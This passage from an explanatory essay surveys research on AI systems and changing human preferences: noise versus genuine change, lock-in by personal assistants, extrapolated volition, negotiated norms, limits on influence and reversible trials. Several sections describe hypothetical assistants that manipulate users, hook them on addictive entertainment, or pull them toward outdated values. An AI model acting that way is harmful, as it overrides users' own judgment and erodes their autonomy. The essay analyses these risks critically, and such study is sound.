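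Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express whether people want to become someone with the new tastes. Adding this information would separate the two cases for a driver who welcomes one change and dreads the other. It would not settle what to do about someone who rejects both changes, or someone who would be glad to be hooked.

### Changed minds and noisy answers

An AI system has to establish that someone's preferences have changed before it decides how to treat the change, because people also give different answers when they are tired or undecided. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how many children depended on the patient, how many years of life a transplant would add,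 and how much the patient used to drink.

Each session had 60 such choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They changed it more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

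Keswani and colleagues then trained simple AI models on each person's answers from one session and tested them on that person's later answers. For the 153 least stable people, the predictions got worse over time in three of four tests. The decline was smaller for everyone else. Part of this result comes from the grouping itself, because the researchers used the same answers to decide who was unstable. Still, it shows that a model of someone's moral views can start to become outdated within days.

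The models could not show why people changed. The most consistent participants gradually relied on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. They may also have got bored and started taking shortcuts, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

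Repeating a question within a session can help measure noise. Suppose the pollster asks the driver twice in one hour whether she would like a post-work society, and she says 3 and then 5. If she says 5 a year later, the pollster has little reason to think that her tastes have changed. If she says 3 twice this year and 7 twice next year, something has probably changed, but the pollster can't tell from her answers whether she learned something or her assistant wore her down.

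### Assistants that hold people to their old values

An assistant that responds to every changed answer will often be reacting to noise, but one that responds too slowly may keep acting on values its user is outgrowing. If slow responses held back a whole society in this way, the result would be a form of lock-in, where present preferences become so fixed that later changes of mind have no effect.

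Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of this risk. Each simulated person has a personal assistant that keeps a record of her values. Her values shift a little at random, and also move towards her neighbours' values, values that suit current conditions, and the assistant's record. Because the record is partly out of date, it slows the change in her values.

A simpler version without neighbours or chance shows how large the effect can be. Suppose conditions shift by one point a year, and a person closes a tenth of the gap between her values and those conditions each year. Without an assistant, her values settle 10 points behind, because closing a tenth of that gap moves them one point a year, as fast as conditions shift.

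If she has an assistant that updates its record by a tenth of the difference each year, the record ends up trailing her by 10 points. If the assistant also pulls her a fifth of the way towards the record each year, she loses two points a year and has to learn three to keep pace, so she settles 30 points behind. If the assistant updated its record by half the difference each year, she would settle only 14 points behind.

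Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that assistants that adapt more readily reduce the risk of lock-in. They also describe a trap in which a user and her assistant come to share views that no longer match the world. She trusts the assistant because it agrees with her, so she keeps using it.

The model assumes that some set of values suits current conditions best, and that people do better the closer their own values are to it. People debating post-work life disagree partly about that assumption. If machines take over all paid work, a person who still values self-reliance would count as behind the times in the model, though she might be right. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claim and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity.

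Their assistants also influence people only by pulling them towards values they held in the past. An assistant that steered its user towards something new, such as the addictive entertainment, would pose a different danger. Updating its record quickly would not prevent this, because the assistant would soon record that she loves the entertainment.

### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should serve humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The idea is attractive because it would remove projection bias. An idealised bus driver, for example, would know exactly what her tenth year without a job would be like and how she would feel about it.

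The strongest objection to the proposal is that even a perfect forecast would not settle whether a driver's present rating of life without work or her adapted one should count. The result could depend on how the designers idealise her. An idealised driver who has lived without work for years will probably choose that life, but one who has only read a perfect description of it may not.

Nobody can interview the idealised driver either. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach the required state of mind, or that researchers could use people's biased and inconsistent statements to infer what someone in that state would want. In their terms, extrapolated volition is a privileged reward, and someone has to specify the privileged self.

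A more modest version would correct only people's factual mistakes, such as a false belief that the payments would stop. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a partial solution. It works when people's preferences change because they learn something, but gives no guidance when their underlying values change.

### Agreed norms instead of preferences

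Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that designers should align AI systems with standards that suit each system's role, rather than with preferences, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. It would not claim to be sure what its user wants, and when she faced a hard choice, it would help her understand the options without pretending to know which was best. It would let her values develop and would not manipulate her.

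This is closer to current practice than it sounds, because the people whose judgments developers use to train chatbots already apply a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask them whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally like it.

The approach handles the addictive entertainment better than any sum of ratings could, because an assistant that got the driver hooked would be a bad one however highly she rated the result. If she asked it about a post-work society, it could tell her how the payments would work and how retired people in her position have fared, then leave the decision to her.

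But people may agree on a standard only because they understand it differently. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Yet some people who asked for it wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. "Do not manipulate" could be just as ambiguous. If an assistant mentions the benefits of free time every morning, one person might think it is manipulating her, while another might call that useful information.

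The negotiators would also rely on their present tastes, as members of a citizens' assembly do. If the negotiators agreed that a good assistant encourages its user to find a job, that standard could remain in place after the reasons for it no longer apply.

Standards for assistants also do not settle the collective choice. Every assistant in the country could respect its user's wishes while employers replaced their staff one by one. The driver would then lose the society she preferred, even though no assistant had manipulated her.

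### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern how they do it. They propose that a system should try to improve people's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments.
- The person should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
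- The system should change her preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less sure it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The addictive entertainment example shows why one constraint would not be enough. Someone who is hooked might endorse the result in hindsight, and the system could have hooked her without telling her anything false. The limit on influence is more likely to prevent this. Her rating of the entertainment rises by five points in one period, so a limit of one point per period would rule it out.

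The same limit would rule out the driver's adaptation to post-work life, since the numbers are identical. A slower transition would not change this. Kanwal and Tran describe one of their limits as a limit on speed, but their formula caps how far a person's preferences may be from a baseline at any one time. With a cap of one point, the driver's preferences could never move more than one point from the baseline, even over fifty years.

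The baseline again has to be chosen. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline could be minimal intervention in some settings and, in education, what a human tutor would have done. They add that no intervention is a poor baseline where people are already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

The most serious objection is that someone still has to decide which changes are improvements. Kanwal and Tran concede this, leaving the size of each limit unspecified and presenting the framework as a way of making such judgments public. That is useful, because people can't debate a limit on influence unless they know what it is. But the framework doesn't specify who should set the limit, and a company that profits when people use its product has an obvious interest in a generous one.

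### Asking again and keeping a way back

Designers who cannot say in advance which changes are legitimate could proceed in small steps, ask people again after each one, and keep each step reversible. In a regional trial of post-work life, for example, the bus company could keep its depot open and go on training drivers until residents had voted on whether to continue the trial.

The example with ten periods shows a weakness in this plan. Before the change, people prefer jobs by 6 to 3. One period after it, they prefer post-work life by 8 to 2. If they voted every period, they would always choose to stay where they were. A society that began with jobs would keep them, but if it tried post-work life even briefly, it would never return. The first step would decide the outcome even if people voted freely and could easily go back.

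Carroll and colleagues identify the same difficulty in AI training. Regularly retraining a system on its users' latest preferences may not prevent lock-in, because a user whose preferences the system has already locked in may say that she wants things to stay as they are.

Repeated questions therefore need further safeguards. People could spend a few months away from the new arrangement before answering. If the driver went back to work for a season and still preferred post-work life, her preference would be more convincing than if she had never gone back. A break from the entertainment might also let a craving fade. Pollsters could compare her answers with those of similar people in a region that had kept its jobs. Someone other than the company that runs the system should ask the questions, because an assistant that can shape its user's tastes can also shape her answers about them.

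These protections take time and money. The bus company would have to pay for a depot it might never need again. Some options might disappear during the trial anyway, for example if experienced drivers retired and nobody wanted to replace them.

Delay also has a downside. In the example, a society that waits three periods before moving to post-work life scores 18 for those periods, 3 for the next one and 48 for the remaining six, for a total of 69. Moving at once would have scored 75, so each period of waiting lowers the total by two points. A driver with a bad back, or one near the end of her life, would have good reason to object to a long series of trials.

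The value of the delay depends on how likely the change is to be capture. Suppose designers score a welcome change by people's adapted ratings and capture by their original ratings, and that a point means the same in both. After the first period, going ahead gains two points per period if the change is welcome, because people rate their lives at 8 instead of 6. It loses three points per period if the change is capture, because the rating is 3 instead of 6. Going ahead is therefore better on average only if the designers are more than 60% sure that the change is welcome.

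The designers should demand more certainty than that if people might be unable to go back. If a trial could reveal capture within a period or two, and people could then leave, the designers could accept less. Pausing without running a trial or consulting anyone leaves the designers as unsure as before, and still loses two points a period if the change would have been welcome.
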